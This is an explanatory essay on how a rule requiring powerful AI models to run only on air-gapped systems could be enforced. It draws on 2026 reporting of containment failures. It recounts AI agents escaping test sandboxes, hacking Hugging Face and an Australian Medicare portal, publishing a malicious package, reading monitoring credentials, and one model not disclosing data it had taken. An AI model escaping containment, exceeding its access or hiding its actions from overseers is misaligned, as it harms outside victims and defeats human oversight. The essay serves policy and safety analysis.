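# Enforcing a rule that powerful AI models run only on disconnected systems

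## What an isolation rule asks for and what an enforcer must prove

An isolation rule requires a given AI model to run only on a dedicated computer system with no internet connection. Armed forces and the operators of some industrial plants have long kept sensitive computers off outside networks. The idea of treating AI models the same way gained public attention in 2026, after several developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. In October several hundred scientists asked developers to disconnect, by default, any model able to carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI said it now trains its frontier models (its most capable ones) without live internet access. Neither the request nor OpenAI's policy binds other developers. A rule for every developer in every country would need an authority to enforce it, and that authority would need a way to check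 whether developers were complying.

### Weights, clusters and connections

A trained AI model is a file containing billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. A program gives the model examples or tasks, measures how far its outputs fall short, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have done better. Inference means running the finished model. The computer combines the weights, which stay fixed, with input text to produce a reply.

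Training and running a model both require specialised chips. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so operators link many chips with fast cables into a cluster that works as one system. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, but running a single copy takes far fewer. Anyone with the model file and enough hardware can run the model, with or without the developer's permission. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice a theft.

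On its own, a model only turns inputs into outputs. It can act on other computers because developers wrap it in software that runs its output as a command on some machine and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop can go on for hours. Developers call the model and this software together an agent. The model can reach whatever that machine can reach, including the internet if the machine has a route to it.

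The route becomes dangerous once a model can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Developers now test for this ability. In one evaluation, ExploitGym, agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Rescorla (2026) wrote in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that existing models can already mount sophisticated cyberattacks. An industry letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, lists hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure among the likely victims of AI-enabled attacks. A connected model with these skills can reach a very large number of poorly defended machines.

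Developers normally test a model in a sandbox, a software environment meant to limit what a program can reach. The same skills also undermine this safeguard, because a sandbox has flaws of its own and a model that is good at finding flaws is better at escaping. An air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from every outside network, removes the escape route. The chips in an air-gapped cluster still exchange data with one another, but not with any outside network.

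Journalists use the term more loosely. The news agency dpa-AFX, reporting on the scientists' letter, defined air gapping as physical or logical isolation. Logical isolation uses software settings to separate equipment that stays plugged into a network. An enforcer who accepted that definition would have to check settings as well as cables, and someone can change settings remotely.

### The scientists' letter

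The scientists' open letter, published on 13 October 2026, makes three recommendations, which dpa-AFX quoted in full. First, organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should immediately adopt high-assurance containment and "initially default to air gapping". Second, an international body, set up in consultation with governments and with experts in both AI and cybersecurity, should standardise containment methods that allow models more access to the outside than an air gap does, and should record and track containment failures. Third, organisations must report security incidents involving such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

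The signatories therefore recommend the air gap as a short-term measure, in wording that BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) quotes, and they expect standards for safe connection to replace it. They accept that some models will stay online in the meantime. InfoCom reported that they want developers of these models to weigh each permission against the developers' limited ability to predict what the model will do with it. Главком's Ukrainian report *Вчені закликали обмежити ШІ* states explicitly that the signatories do not propose taking every AI tool off the internet.

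The recommendation makes isolation the default during development, testing and deployment, although NDTV's syndicated report, *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, at one point describes the demand as disconnection during testing. Isolation would be most disruptive in deployment, because customers ordinarily reach a model over the internet. Those customers include security teams. An industry letter published by OpenAI and backed by more than 150 organisations includes the principle that more defenders should get access to cyber-capable AI, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. Defenders cannot log in from outside to an air-gapped model, so they would need copies installed on their own isolated systems, and an enforcer would have more copies to track.

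Counts of the signatories vary with the date and the outlet, most likely because people kept signing. NDTV's syndicated report gave more than 200. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report of 13 October, gave around 400, dpa-AFX gave 463 from 34 countries, and InfoCom counted 499 on 19 October. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and Stuart Russell, author of a standard AI textbook. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who co-lead the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, also signed, as did Gillian Hadfield, who sits on the Canadian prime minister's AI advisory council. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, told the Canadian technology news site BetaKit that the drafters had first talked with people in both the AI and security communities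 (Riehl 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

According to Reuters's summary, the signatories also consider voluntary industry commitments insufficient and want independent oversight. In September, six large technology companies had signed a White House accord that had no formal enforcement mechanism. In the recommendations as dpa-AFX quoted them, "must" applies only to reporting incidents, while organisations "should" use air gapping. A binding isolation rule would go further by making the recommended default a duty and giving someone the job of checking compliance.

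### Careless engineering or unpredictable models

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He had given his view of the incidents on 1 October, before the letter appeared, in an interview with Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he told the magazine that the rogue agents came from leaky sandboxes. CNA summarises his position as claiming that the incidents primarily reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI.

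The two sides are closer on the facts than this suggests. The signatories themselves blame insufficient sandboxing, and InfoCom reports that they see the breaches partly as a failure of basic cybersecurity that safer test environments could have prevented. Unlike LeCun, they think the models' behaviour was also at fault, and that it will stay hard to predict until research on alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend) has advanced. Bengio had already argued this in July, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, when he wrote that agents are willing to cheat and deceive in pursuit of unintended goals. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle position between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

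LeCun's diagnosis is compatible with enforcement, because outside checks are a natural remedy if companies leave sandboxes open through carelessness. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, shares much of his diagnosis. In her response to Bengio, which The Indian Express also reported, she objected to calling an agent reckless when an organisation had designed it, released it and failed to contain it. She therefore called for testing obligations, duties to report incidents, liability for foreseeable harm and enforceable conditions that a company must meet before it releases autonomous capabilities.

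The disagreement affects how strict those checks need to be. If the only threat is carelessness, a competent inspection of cables and settings should catch most faults. If the model may exploit any opening, the separation must also withstand attempts from inside, and a small fault that no human would have noticed can be enough to defeat it. Better engineering could in principle make connected models safe, but the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* estimates that robust containment will likely take years, while capabilities advance much faster. On that estimate, the "initial" default could last a long time.

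As of mid-October 2026, coverage of the letter had identified no country that requires isolation by law. NDTV reported that the United States has no federal law specifically governing these models and that the Trump administration opposes any binding regulation that could hinder innovation. The European Union has a general AI law, the AI Act, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters four days before the letter appeared that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage risks and maintain cybersecurity, but it does not require them to take a model offline. According to Riehl, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate testing, evaluation and release, but this remains only an idea. The coverage did not survey national laws worldwide,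 so another country could have an isolation requirement.

### Five things an enforcer must establish

If states adopted a binding rule, an enforcer who wanted to say truthfully that developers were keeping it would have to establish five things: who holds a covered model, where that model runs, that the system it runs on is disconnected, that the system stays disconnected, and that someone has the authority and the means to act on a breach. All five must hold, so certainty about one does not make up for doubt about another. An enforcer who was 90 per cent sure of each, with independent uncertainties, would be only 59 per cent sure of all five. If one condition is in doubt, the rule may still prevent accidents at the companies it reaches, but the enforcer cannot justifiably claim that no covered model is online.

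The enforcer must first identify everyone who holds a powerful model. The leading developers are few and well known, but their models also reach cloud companies, outside testers and customers. InfoCom reported that in the cases Anthropic disclosed, the environment left connected by mistake belonged to a testing partner. Thieves will not register their copies, and the enforcer cannot list every holder of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* concludes that nobody can contain such models once their developers have released them. One missing holder is enough to defeat the rule, because inspectors could certify every site on their list while an unlisted copy ran online.

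Knowing a covered model's name still does not tell an inspector where it is running. A company can run one copy in a data centre it has reported to the enforcer and another in rented space abroad, since moving the model only requires moving a file. The enforcer therefore has to show both that the model is on the cluster under inspection and that it is on no other. If the enforcer has the wrong location, inspectors may find an isolated cluster that is not running the covered model. Technical checks of what a cluster is running could help with the first task. Mauricio Baker led a session on such checks at the AI Security Forum (2025). Its topics included open challenges and possible uses, such as detecting rogue deployments and verifying international agreements. The second task is harder, because inspecting known sites cannot show that there are no unknown ones.

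At the right location, an enforcer must establish that particular machines are physically disconnected. A single overlooked route makes that conclusion false, at least for a model capable of finding the route. A cluster with no internet line of its own may share a cable with an office network that has one, or an equipment supplier may have left a line for remote maintenance.

A finding of this kind also goes out of date quickly, because an operator can reconnect the system after an inspection and has ordinary reasons to do so, such as installing updates or serving customers. Even a short connection can have permanent effects. A one-terabyte weights file, a plausible size for a large model, can be copied over a ten-gigabit-per-second link in under fifteen minutes. Restoring the air gap then protects only the original, and the enforcer must again look for an unknown holder. A model can also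 use a brief connection to leave attack software on outside machines, and that software will keep running after the connection closes.

Once an enforcer detects a breach, somebody still has to disconnect the model. That person needs legal power over the operator or the premises, and the practical ability to use it quickly by ordering a shutdown, entering the building or cutting the line. The developer, the data centre and the enforcer may each be in a different country. The international body described in the scientists' letter would set standards and track failures, but the letter's three recommendations give it no power to enter a site or switch anything off.

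## Deciding what counts as disconnected

An isolation rule has to define "disconnected", because companies and reporters use the word for at least five different arrangements. Only a physical air gap removes every network link to the outside. Some of the arrangements depend on hardware that an inspector can look at, and others depend on settings or user accounts that the operator can change within hours.

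### Five arrangements

An inspector can check much of a physical air gap without relying on the operator's software, by following every cable to its end, looking for wireless adapters, and comparing the machines in the racks with the operator's list. The rule's drafters still have to define where the system ends. A large cluster can spread over several buildings linked by fibre, and its cooling and power systems contain computers, some of which connect to the manufacturer. An inspector who looks only at the halls that house the AI chips will miss these computers and connections.

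The remaining danger comes from what people carry in and out. Stuxnet, a sabotage program discovered in 2010, reached control computers with no internet connection at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, most probably on USB drives. Staff also still read an air-gapped model's replies, and a persuasive or misleading reply could lead one of them to take a file outside.

A one-way link is usually a data diode, which has a light source on the sending side, a light sensor on the receiving side, and no hardware for a return signal. An inspector can see which way it points and whether another cable bypasses it.

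The direction of a one-way link determines what it protects. If data can only enter, the model cannot send out commands or its own weights, but contaminated files can still come in and nobody outside can watch what the model is doing. If data can only leave, outsiders cannot send the model instructions, but its weights and attack code can still get out. An outward link blocks replies from the target, which most network attacks need. A few attacks do not need them, such as the Slammer worm of 2003, which spread in single packets. The machine that receives data from an outward link should therefore store what arrives and never run it or pass it on automatically.

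A private network closed by logical isolation keeps a physical route to the internet and relies on software settings, such as firewall rules, to block it. An inspector therefore learns little from tracing the cables and has to read the settings and logs. A wrong setting, or a flaw in the software that applies the settings, can open the network. OpenAI described the environment for its July 2026 cyber tests as "highly isolated", although models in it could install software through an internal server that acted as a proxy for outside software libraries. The models escaped by exploiting vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

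Some developers give a model stored copies of web pages in place of the live web. The computer running the model may still have a connection, since an operator can keep the store behind an air gap or merely behind a firewall rule, so an inspector has to check the network as well as the store. The inspector also needs to know whether a request for a missing page returns an error, as it does when staff filled the store in advance, or makes the system fetch the page on demand, which requires a live connection. Even a store without such a connection needs refreshing from time to time, and pages copied from the open web may contain text that someone planted to mislead a model.

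A system that only approved users can reach is still online. ITPro reported that OpenAI planned a trusted partner system of this kind, limited to known groups. An inspector can learn who may use the model from the list of accounts, the identity checks and the login records, but not what the model can reach. A thief may obtain a password, or an approved user may connect the model's output to a machine on the internet. Limiting users is a reasonable defence against misuse by strangers, but it does much less to stop a model from breaking out during an approved user's session.

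### Online services, training and testing

A model sold as an online service cannot meet a strict isolation rule, because customers reach it over the internet. Disconnecting the cluster that runs it would end the service.

The problem extends to the customer's own computers. When a customer uses the model as an agent, the model's reply becomes a command on a machine that the developer does not control. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for customers who build agents, warns that code written by an agent can use whatever network is available to its environment, and advises customers to allow outbound traffic only to approved addresses. In that arrangement, the customer decides what the agent's code can reach, and an inspector in the developer's data centre cannot see the decision.

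A rule could exempt online services, prohibit them for covered models, or require customers to run copies on their own isolated systems. OpenAI's published approach amounts to an exemption. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, assigns containment in sandboxes to the research stage. It relies on alignment tests and close monitoring for models used inside the company, and on protections against misuse and misalignment for models on sale.

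OpenAI treats research differently because, as *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains, models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, so they may behave worse than a released model. This is a good argument for strict isolation during training, but a weaker one for connecting the finished model, because safety training mostly changes what a model is inclined to do and leaves much of its ability to attack computers in place.

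Training and testing can follow a strict rule more closely because the developer knows in advance most of what the cluster will need. Staff can load the examples, tasks and scoring programs before a run starts, and no customer is waiting for a reply. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The remaining tests may need it, so a binding rule would have to say whether they are allowed.

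In practice, developers do not load everything once and then disconnect. Training needs access to many resources and tools, according to an anonymous OpenAI security engineer whose September post on X appears in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments in which models train. The engineer thought the frequent comments telling OpenAI to just unplug its models showed how far public understanding had drifted from conditions in the laboratories. The same engineer still considered sandboxing a tractable problem, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

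### What still has to cross the boundary

An isolated cluster still needs deliveries from outside, but training data is easy to carry in. A collection of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), at roughly four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes and fits on a few large hard disks. Staff can scan the data and then bring it in once. Teaching a model to browse or use applications takes more preparation, because the developer also has to supply the websites and applications.

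Software updates arrive far more often. Operating systems and chip drivers need fixes as people discover flaws, and researchers change their own code daily. Refusing updates leaves known flaws that a cyber-capable model inside the system may find, but accepting them opens a regular way in. The usual compromise is to download an update on a separate machine, check the supplier's digital signature, scan the file, and then carry it across or send it over a link that only carries data inward. The signature proves who issued the update, but the update could still be malicious if the supplier's own computers were compromised.

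Results leave the system, and outward transfers concern an enforcer most. A person can read a short table of test scores before releasing it, but nobody can read through a file of trained weights to see whether it contains anything else. Yet a company that wants to sell the model must eventually take the weights out of the training cluster, and the air gap around that cluster no longer protects the copy that has left.

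Monitoring is harder to fit behind an air gap. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the likely violation involves a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If those teams work elsewhere, an outward one-way link could carry the alert to them but could not carry back an order to pause, so somebody on site must be able to stop the run.

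Staff can move data in and out of a system. A researcher who logs in from another city uses a connection that carries data both ways, and one who comes to the building may bring a phone or laptop. A strict air gap rules out remote login. According to InfoCom, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that such a gap would in effect mean installing research teams inside data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the gain justified the burden for a company acting alone.

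### OpenAI's restrictions of August and October 2026

OpenAI is an example of how a developer chooses among these arrangements. In July, its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

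The August post set out stricter standards for the workloads that resumed. OpenAI now required stronger sandboxes for any workload that executes code written by a model, and had added controls to isolate higher-risk workloads from the internet. It designed these controls so that compromising a single workload or supporting service would not by itself open the internet or other internal networks. This standard is sensible, but it depends on the barriers failing independently, and one misconfigured service that several barriers rely on can defeat them all. The strictest safeguards applied to cyber-related work and to workloads involving Astra, then an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capability. A significant number of workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to the new environments.

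The August measures failed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. The company paused its frontier training, resumed it on 1 October, and described its revised approach on 23 October.

The most visible part of the October policy is the stored web, a large indexed collection of saved pages that OpenAI built. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* adds that models also use simulated internet environments. Agents keep their browsers and coding tools, as Engadget reported, but use them inside this closed setting, and only authorised agents may communicate with one another. OpenAI called the result an "offline world" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI said in the same statement that the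 model that escaped on 20 September had got out of that world, so the stored pages were already in place and did not prevent the escape. The changes since then are to the barriers around the stored pages.

OpenAI describes those barriers as a "strict security boundary" around the resources that an agent is authorised to use. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, the surrounding infrastructure has to enforce the boundary even against sustained and sophisticated attempts to breach it. This is a demanding test, and it allows for the possibility that the model itself is the attacker. But OpenAI decides what to authorise. Its stated goal, quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, is always to be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access" to the live internet. A narrow connection that the company has approved is consistent with that goal.

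After July, OpenAI reduced the number of links through which a model might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication (checking the identity of users and programs), according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI's testers still found weaknesses in almost all of the services with these links, although the company says they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit unnoticed. It has since tightened the restrictions. It still considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing require outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

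OpenAI's training environment therefore holds stored web content behind logical isolation, with a few supervised links to the outside. A reader could easily take "no internet access" to mean an air gap. Some of the links look replaceable. Metrics and logs could leave over a one-way link, and a server inside the cluster could handle authentication, as one must on any disconnected network. The obstacle to full disconnection may come more from how the company's research systems developed than from anything inherent in training a model, though an outsider cannot judge this without a full list of the connections and their uses.

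OpenAI will keep the policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget noted that it has not disclosed what those improvements would be. A voluntary policy can leave this open because the company can change it at any time. Under a binding rule, an outside authority would have to decide when the safeguards were good enough, and it would need criteria that developers could read beforehand.

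Anthropic had begun restricting internet access about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, but reports differ on what it restricted. InfoCom and The New Indian Express describe a limit on internet access for its newest models, whereas TechCentral.ie reported that the company had disabled live web access for its internal evaluations. These could be partial descriptions of one policy, but an inspector would have to check different things under each. A ban on access during evaluations alone would not cover training, and a ban for only the newest models would exclude older ones that may also be able to carry out attacks. OpenAI's policy covers training and most evaluation of its frontier models. A common rule for both companies would have to specify which models and stages of work it covers and which connections it permits.

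### Reactor safety systems in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already enforces an isolation requirement of this more specific kind. Its 2009 regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, requires nuclear power plant operators to provide "high assurance" that they have adequately protected their digital systems against cyberattack. It covers the systems that perform safety, security and emergency functions, and any supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. The regulation does not prescribe an air gap. Each operator writes a cybersecurity plan, which becomes a binding part of its licence once the NRC approves it.

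The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable design, which arranges a nuclear plant's computers in levels and puts the safety systems at the most protected level. Data may flow outwards from the protected levels, but a computer at an outer level may not open a connection inwards. Plants commonly enforce the main boundary with data diodes or air gaps. The guide also excludes wireless connections for safety systems, and operators control the USB drives and laptops that technicians use for maintenance.

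Specialist teams inspect a plant's cybersecurity every two years and can check its records against the equipment itself. The NRC also stations resident inspectors at every operating plant, although their work covers much more than computers. Operators must report serious cyberattacks within an hour of discovering them.

In January 2003, before the 2009 regulation, the Slammer worm entered the network of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through the kind of connection such inspections are meant to find, a contractor's line that bypassed the plant's firewall. The worm disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, though the reactor was not operating at the time and the operators had older instruments to fall back on. A review of the firewall's settings could have found nothing wrong, because the line did not go through it.

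The NRC's task is easier than an AI enforcer's would be in several ways. The United States has fewer than a hundred power reactors, at some 55 sites, and nobody can lawfully operate one without a licence. One regulator has authority over every plant, and its inspectors know where each one is. A reactor cannot move, whereas an operator can copy an AI model to another country within minutes. The protected functions also need no outside link. A reactor's protection system reads sensors inside the plant and shuts the reactor down if the readings cross set limits. Isolation makes a plant somewhat less convenient to run but does not stop it from selling electricity, while an online AI service needs its outside link to deliver its product.

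The direction of the threat also differs. Nuclear regulators mainly fear an attacker getting in, so they can let data flow out. With a cyber-capable model, the attacker may already be inside, so an AI rule that copied the nuclear design unchanged would allow an outward link that could carry stolen weights or attack code.

The evidence behind an approval would also be weaker. A reactor's safety system performs a fixed set of functions that engineers can specify and test. OpenAI wants developers to work towards safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that an activity is acceptably safe, before they continue frontier training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

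The nuclear industry's method of defining isolation would still transfer to AI. Each nuclear operator writes a plan listing its protected systems and the data flows between them and the outside, and the regulator approves it. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would have to list every link for metrics, logging or authentication, with its direction, purpose and the machine at the other end. Inspectors could then treat any unlisted link as a violation, even if no model had ever used it.

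## How long containment failures went unnoticed in 2026

An approved list of links helps an inspector only if the operator knows which links its system has. In 2026 several AI companies did not know which links their systems had. Their models got online from systems that staff believed were isolated, or broke into outside computers during tests, and the companies often found out weeks or months later. The dates in the table come mainly from the companies' own accounts and from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

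| Developer and victim | Date of event | When the developer learned | When outsiders heard | Who detected it | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI; Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Unknown flaw in a shared software service |
| OpenAI; Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Government 10 September; public 24 September | OpenAI, in a later review | Unintended actions by a model looking up answers |
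| Anthropic; three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Victims from 27 July; public 30 July | Anthropic, in a later review | Misconfigured test environment |
| Meta; one company | Not given | Not given | Public 5 August | Not given | Misconfigured test environment |
| Google; three companies | May | Not given | Public 18 September | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI; frontier training run | 20 September | Before 1 October | Late September | OpenAI | Misconfiguration |

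One news agency dated the last case 2 September. OpenAI ended its training pause over that failure on 1 October, so it must have noticed the failure within 29 days if the earlier date is right, or within 11 if the later one is. InfoCom also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got round a test sandbox, but gives no dates.

The table leaves out tests in which somebody connected the model on purpose. In August, for example, OpenAI disclosed incidents during evaluations by outside testers. One of them, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had switched on internet access to make its test more realistic. An isolation rule would have to forbid or exempt such a test, but the tester knew about the connection. The Medicare case is less clear. The agent was researching public medical spending, so its task probably included some web access, and OpenAI may have known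 about the connection but not noticed what the agent did with it.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice that containment had failed before its models attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents in its research environment had gained forbidden internet access by 26 May, and an internal team saw instances of it around that time. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

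A second alert came on 5 July, after a shared service broke down. This time the responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and let the cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and on 11 July they began to compromise Hugging Face's systems.

It is hard to say when OpenAI as a company knew about the containment failure. One team had seen forbidden access by about 26 May, but OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack until 20 July, 55 days later. The company acknowledged that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not grasped the significance of what others had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company as writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".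 If an enforcer had asked OpenAI's management in June whether the environment was isolated, they could have honestly given a wrong answer.

OpenAI eventually found out partly by luck. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the company's internal systems. That activity had not contributed to the attack, but while investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials and warned Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server, so they might soon have made the connection themselves.

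OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is a fair description of the alert, but establishing whose models had carried out the attack required evidence from both companies. Such alerts may not always be available. Axios reported that by 19 July the agents had also read credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and an agent with these credentials might be able to interfere with the system that is supposed to report it.

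OpenAI commissioned an analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study risks from AI models, but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore knows about the warnings in May and June mainly from OpenAI.

### Breaches that surfaced in old records

Anthropic had no comparable alert. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it halted all its cyber evaluations and began searching the records of 141,006 runs for signs that a model had got online. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor its testing contractor had known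 that the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's instructions to the models stated that they had no internet access.

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed either. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package to a public registry, whose security systems removed it after about an hour. The removal limited the damage, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its July search.

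The incidents went on long enough for even a slow human reviewer to have stepped in, so a lack of time does not explain the delay. According to Newsbomb's *Anthropic*, a Greek report summarising Anthropic's stock-market listing papers, four models gained unauthorised access, one more than the count in July, and the incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active operation. Anthropic listed real-time log monitoring and checking every internet path before the tests began among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

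Checking the network paths would have been much easier than reading transcripts. A single test request from inside the affected environment, sent before any model ran there, would have exposed the open connection. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic searched, so an inspector who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4 per cent chance of picking even one of the six.

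Six is also too low a count of the runs that would have broken an isolation rule, because such a rule forbids the connection itself. Anthropic published no separate count of runs that had a working connection but did no harm, and outsiders would have had no reason to complain about them.

### The shared testing contractor

Irregular, a startup that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, ran the evaluations in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Its spokesperson said that the Meta episode came from the same test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The Associated Press does not give the cause of the Google case. Because all seven organisations suffered break-ins during tests run by one contractor, these should not be counted as seven independent failures.

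Anthropic attributed its own case to a misunderstanding with Irregular about whether the environment had internet access. A rule that relied on the developer's certificate would not catch this ordinary sort of error between firms, because Anthropic could have certified in good faith that its tests were offline. An enforcer would also have to inspect the contractor's equipment, although one competent inspection there could have protected several developers.

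### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company found the breach during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack and had documented it internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

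OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time. It took up to 55 of those days to record what had happened, and at least 29 more passed before it told the government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He conceded that it should have told them much sooner.

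The notice then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. An enforcer that wants to cut off a connected model quickly would need a staffed contact point as well as a prompt report.

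At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the government might never have known about the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

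On 28 September, the independent research lab Transluce told the Canadian government that AI agents had apparently tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. The earlier attempt dated from 28 May, four months before the report, and the attempts had apparently failed. Transluce thought the activity resembled that of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute it to them.

An AI agent is a poor source of information about its own containment failures. On 15 October, OpenAI published details of four incidents from June. In one of them, a model downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data from a research organisation and did not disclose this, according to Centrum.cz's *AI od OpenAI získala 147 tisíc řádků neveřejných dat a obešla zabezpečení* (2026). A developer who read only the model's final answers would not have learned of the breach.

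### Reporting deadlines and penalties

Governments usually respond to late disclosure with a reporting deadline, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would notify the authorities within days of detecting a problem. But such a deadline starts only when the operator notices something wrong. Under the one-hour reporting duty that applies to American nuclear plants, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 12 August, which would have cut the 84-day delay by about a third. Anthropic's victims would have heard three or four days sooner, but still after at least twelve weeks in which nobody knew.

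To shorten the remaining delays, a rule would have to require operators to look for breaches. They could be required to test connections before each run, keep complete logs and search those logs at fixed intervals. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would partly do this. According to *Thinking Outside the Box*, in the newsletter aicentral, the largest developers would have to report qualifying incidents and preserve model weights and system records for investigators. Both companies' reviews showed that such records can reveal a breach months later. Investigators with access to them can also search for breaches that the company missed or preferred not to find.

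Penalties based on fault are also hard to apply when operators don't know their containment has failed, because they punish only operators who broke the rule knowingly or carelessly. A regulator would have struggled to show that Anthropic knew its tests were connected. It would have had a better case against OpenAI, whose staff had seen forbidden internet access weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Carelessness is easier to argue than knowledge, and a prosecutor could use Anthropic's candid list of the checks it could have made as evidence, so a company's lawyers might well advise against publishing such a list next time.

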